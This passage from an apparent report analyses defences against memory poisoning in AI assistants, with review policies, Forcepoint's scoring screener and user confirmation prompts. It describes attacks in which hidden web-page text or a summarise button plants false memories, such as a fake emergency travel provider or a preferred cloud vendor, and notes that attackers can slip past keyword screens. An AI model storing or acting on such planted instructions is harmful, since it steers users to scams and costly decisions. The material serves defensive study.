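Google says that its internal attack teams test Gemini and that it pays outside researchers who find vulnerabilities. These efforts concern prompt injection in general. Google's report on its web scan doesn't describe how Gemini protects its memory or give an error rate for the products' defences.

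### Deleting memories afterwards

Microsoft advises users to delete any memory they don't remember creating. A user of ChatGPT's older system who took this literally would delete nearly everything, since users had requested fewer than 5% of their memories. Most people would instead keep whatever sounds right. That would work well for "the user is vegetarian", but a regular reader of a blog might accept a planted memory that "this blog is a trusted source".

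Users can review their memories quickly if the store is small. At three seconds an entry, someone with 130 new memories a year would need under seven minutes. A heavy user of a system like Mem0, with 7,300 writes a year, would need about six hours and probably wouldn't do it.

A monthly review also leaves a poisoned entry in place for 15 days on average, even if the user catches every one. If the user asks one question a day that retrieves the entry, it will affect about 15 answers.

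Microsoft also suggests clearing all memory from time to time. This removes every poisoned entry and every useful one, so it has perfect recall and an FPR of 100%. Kasabji proposes reviewing and expiring only memories that are unverified or come from less trusted sources. In the running example, an expiry rule for outside content would remove 95% of the poisoned entries and 5% of the harmless ones. That 5% is 500,000 harmless entries for each day's writes, though many notes from web pages are probably of little use after a few months.

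### Forcepoint's points system

Developers who don't want to rely on the assistant's vendor can add their own screener. In *Beyond Prompt Injection*, Faizan describes one for Forcepoint that scores each memory before storage. Depending on the score, the system can reject the memory, quarantine it, ask the user to confirm it, or store it labeled as untrusted.

The example attack is a web page about travel disruption. Hidden text near the bottom contains an instruction to remember that "ABC Travel Support" is the official emergency booking provider. A browser tool converts the page to plain text, including the hidden instruction, and the assistant saves the claim. When the user's flight is cancelled a month later, the assistant recommends the fake company.

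Four signals add points to a memory's risk score:

- 30 points for phrases that ask for lasting influence, such as "remember this" or "from now on";
- 30 points for a contact, company or domain that the organisation hasn't encountered before;
- 40 points for contradicting an existing memory, which also holds the new one until the user confirms it;
- 20 points for changing a sensitive category, such as payment instructions or emergency contacts.

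A fifth signal, the reputation of the source, has three levels, but no points are assigned to them. Faizan also gives no cut-offs for the four outcomes, so developers would have to set their own.

Faizan reports no test on harmless entries, but the studies of ChatGPT allow a rough estimate of the first signal's FPR. Users had explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something in 4.6% of the memory updates that Zaman and Hoque examined. They identified these requests by searching for words like "remember this", so a screener that searched users' messages for the same words would have an FPR of about 4.6%. Even if every attack contained such a phrase, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 / 0.046, or about 22, while the cost rule needed at least 100. The false alarms would also fall on memories that users had specifically asked for, which they would miss most.

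A points system can combine weak signals like this one into a strong one. If the signals are independent, the correct method is to multiply their likelihood ratios, which is equivalent to adding the logarithms. Adding points does this if each signal's points are proportional to the logarithm of its ratio. Measuring the ratios requires a collection of harmless entries as well as attacks. Without both, nobody can tell whether 40 points for a contradiction and 30 for a new contact are close to right.

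Faizan also published a short program to demonstrate the idea, and stresses that it isn't production code. Its rules differ from the list above. It searches a memory for four groups of words or patterns and adds 25 points for each group it finds, plus 25 if the user hasn't confirmed the memory. A total of 50 or more counts as risky. Applying these rules by hand to some invented entries gives the following scores:

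| Entry | Confirmed by the user | Score | Risky? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC Travel Support is the official emergency booking provider | No | 100 | Yes |
| This blog is a trusted source for citations | No | 50 | Yes |
| ABC Travel handles flight changes | No | 25 | No |
| The user is vegetarian | No | 25 | No |
| The user works in customer support | No | 50 | Yes |
| The user writes code in Node.js | No | 50 | Yes |
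| The user's emergency contact is Maria | Yes | 50 | Yes |

The program catches the blog, but it also flags the support worker for the word "support" and the programmer because "Node.js" looks like a web address. An attacker who avoids the listed words gets through, as in the third row. The program still rates Maria's entry as risky after the user has confirmed it, because the entry contains both "emergency" and "contact".

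In practice, the program treats almost any unconfirmed entry as risky if it matches a single pattern. If an assistant saved 95% of its entries without being asked, as ChatGPT did, and never asked the user to confirm them, nearly all entries would start halfway to the cut-off.

The program also checks memories when it retrieves them, not when it stores them, and if it flags one as risky, it gives a warning instead of a personalised answer. With ten memories per question, as in Mem0, and a 10% chance that each harmless one matches a pattern, about 65% of questions would get the warning. A real product would presumably drop only the risky memory. Faizan suggests having a language model examine memories that score medium or high, which would reduce false alarms but couldn't catch attacks that the rules had scored as low.

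### Asking the user to decide

Some doubtful entries contain nothing that would let a screener tell automatically whether they are genuine. Suppose a user's landlord changes banks, and the assistant reads the new account number in an email. Under Faizan's system, this entry gets 60 points because it contradicts an existing memory and changes payment instructions. A criminal's email with a false account number would also get 60. Unlike a screener, the user can phone the landlord to check, so it makes sense to ask the user.

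How often the assistant can ask depends on what triggers the question. The table uses the running example's 10 million daily writes and split by source, and assumes that every user has the same mix of sources. The heavy user makes 7,300 writes a year and the light user 130.

| The assistant asks about | Questions a day, all users | Attacks among them | Heavy user, per year | Light user, per year |
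|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every write | 10,000,000 | 100 | 7,300 | 130 |
| Every write from outside content | 500,000 | 95 | 365 | 6.5 |
| Every write that a screener flags | 40,080 | 80 | 29 | 0.5 |
| Flagged writes from outside content | 2,076 | 76 | 1.5 | 0.03 |

The last policy produces about one question for every nineteen under the third, and about 1 in 27 of its questions concerns a real attack. That is still far below Axelsson's limit of one in two, but someone who sees a question less than twice a year has had little chance to get used to it.

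The third row uses Bhowmik's FPR of 0.4%. The number of questions is proportional to the FPR, so at the 4.0% that ProtectAI's classifier had on memory-like entries, a heavy user would see about 290 questions a year.

Asking the user adds a second point of failure, because the user has to read the question and refuse. If users refuse 90% of the poisoned entries that the screener shows them, the third policy stops 72 attacks a day, and users answer about 560 questions for each attack stopped. If they have stopped reading and refuse only 20%, it stops 16 attacks a day, with about 2,500 questions for each. At ten seconds per question, the time spent per attack stopped rises from an hour and a half to seven hours. Both refusal rates are illustrative. A developer could measure the real rate by occasionally showing volunteers a planted entry and counting how many refuse it.

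It also matters what the assistant does when the user ignores the question. If it saves the entry, an inattentive user has no protection. If it discards the entry, the same user loses about 500 harmless memories for every poisoned one. Quarantining the entry for a limited time only postpones the choice between saving and discarding it.

Asking users about every write would have been bearable with ChatGPT's older memory system. Users with memories in Zaman and Hoque's study had about nine each, so they would have answered that many questions over their whole history. Users in Dash and colleagues' study would have answered about 32 each, often more than one in a single conversation. At 20 writes a day, asking every time would be unworkable.

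Assistants can also ask users about memories for reasons other than security, which could help keep people's attention. Dash and colleagues found that 84% of memories were directly grounded in what the user had said. The other 16% weren't necessarily wrong, but a user would probably want to see them. If about one question in six leads to a useful correction, people have more reason to keep reading the questions than if one in 100,000 does. To protect privacy, Zaman and Hoque recommend that assistants get users' consent before storing health information. Only 256 of the 7,051 memories in their data had a high or extreme privacy risk, so asking only about those would have meant about one question for every three users with memories.

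The question should also include enough information for the user to judge. Someone asked to approve "The accounts team has a new address" would need to see the old address and which email the claim came from. Kasabji recommends recording the origin and date of every memory, which the assistant would need to provide this information.

He also suggests keeping a person in front of actions that can't be undone, such as payments and contracts. These approval requests come up less often and matter more, so people are more likely to read them carefully. But they don't protect against poisoned advice. Microsoft describes a fictional case in which a chief financial officer asks an assistant to compare cloud providers, weeks after clicking a "Summarize with AI" button that planted a preference for one of them. The company signs a contract worth millions with that provider. People approved the deal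 because the assistant's analysis was convincing. To catch the problem, they would have needed to see the planted memory and the page it came from beside the recommendation.
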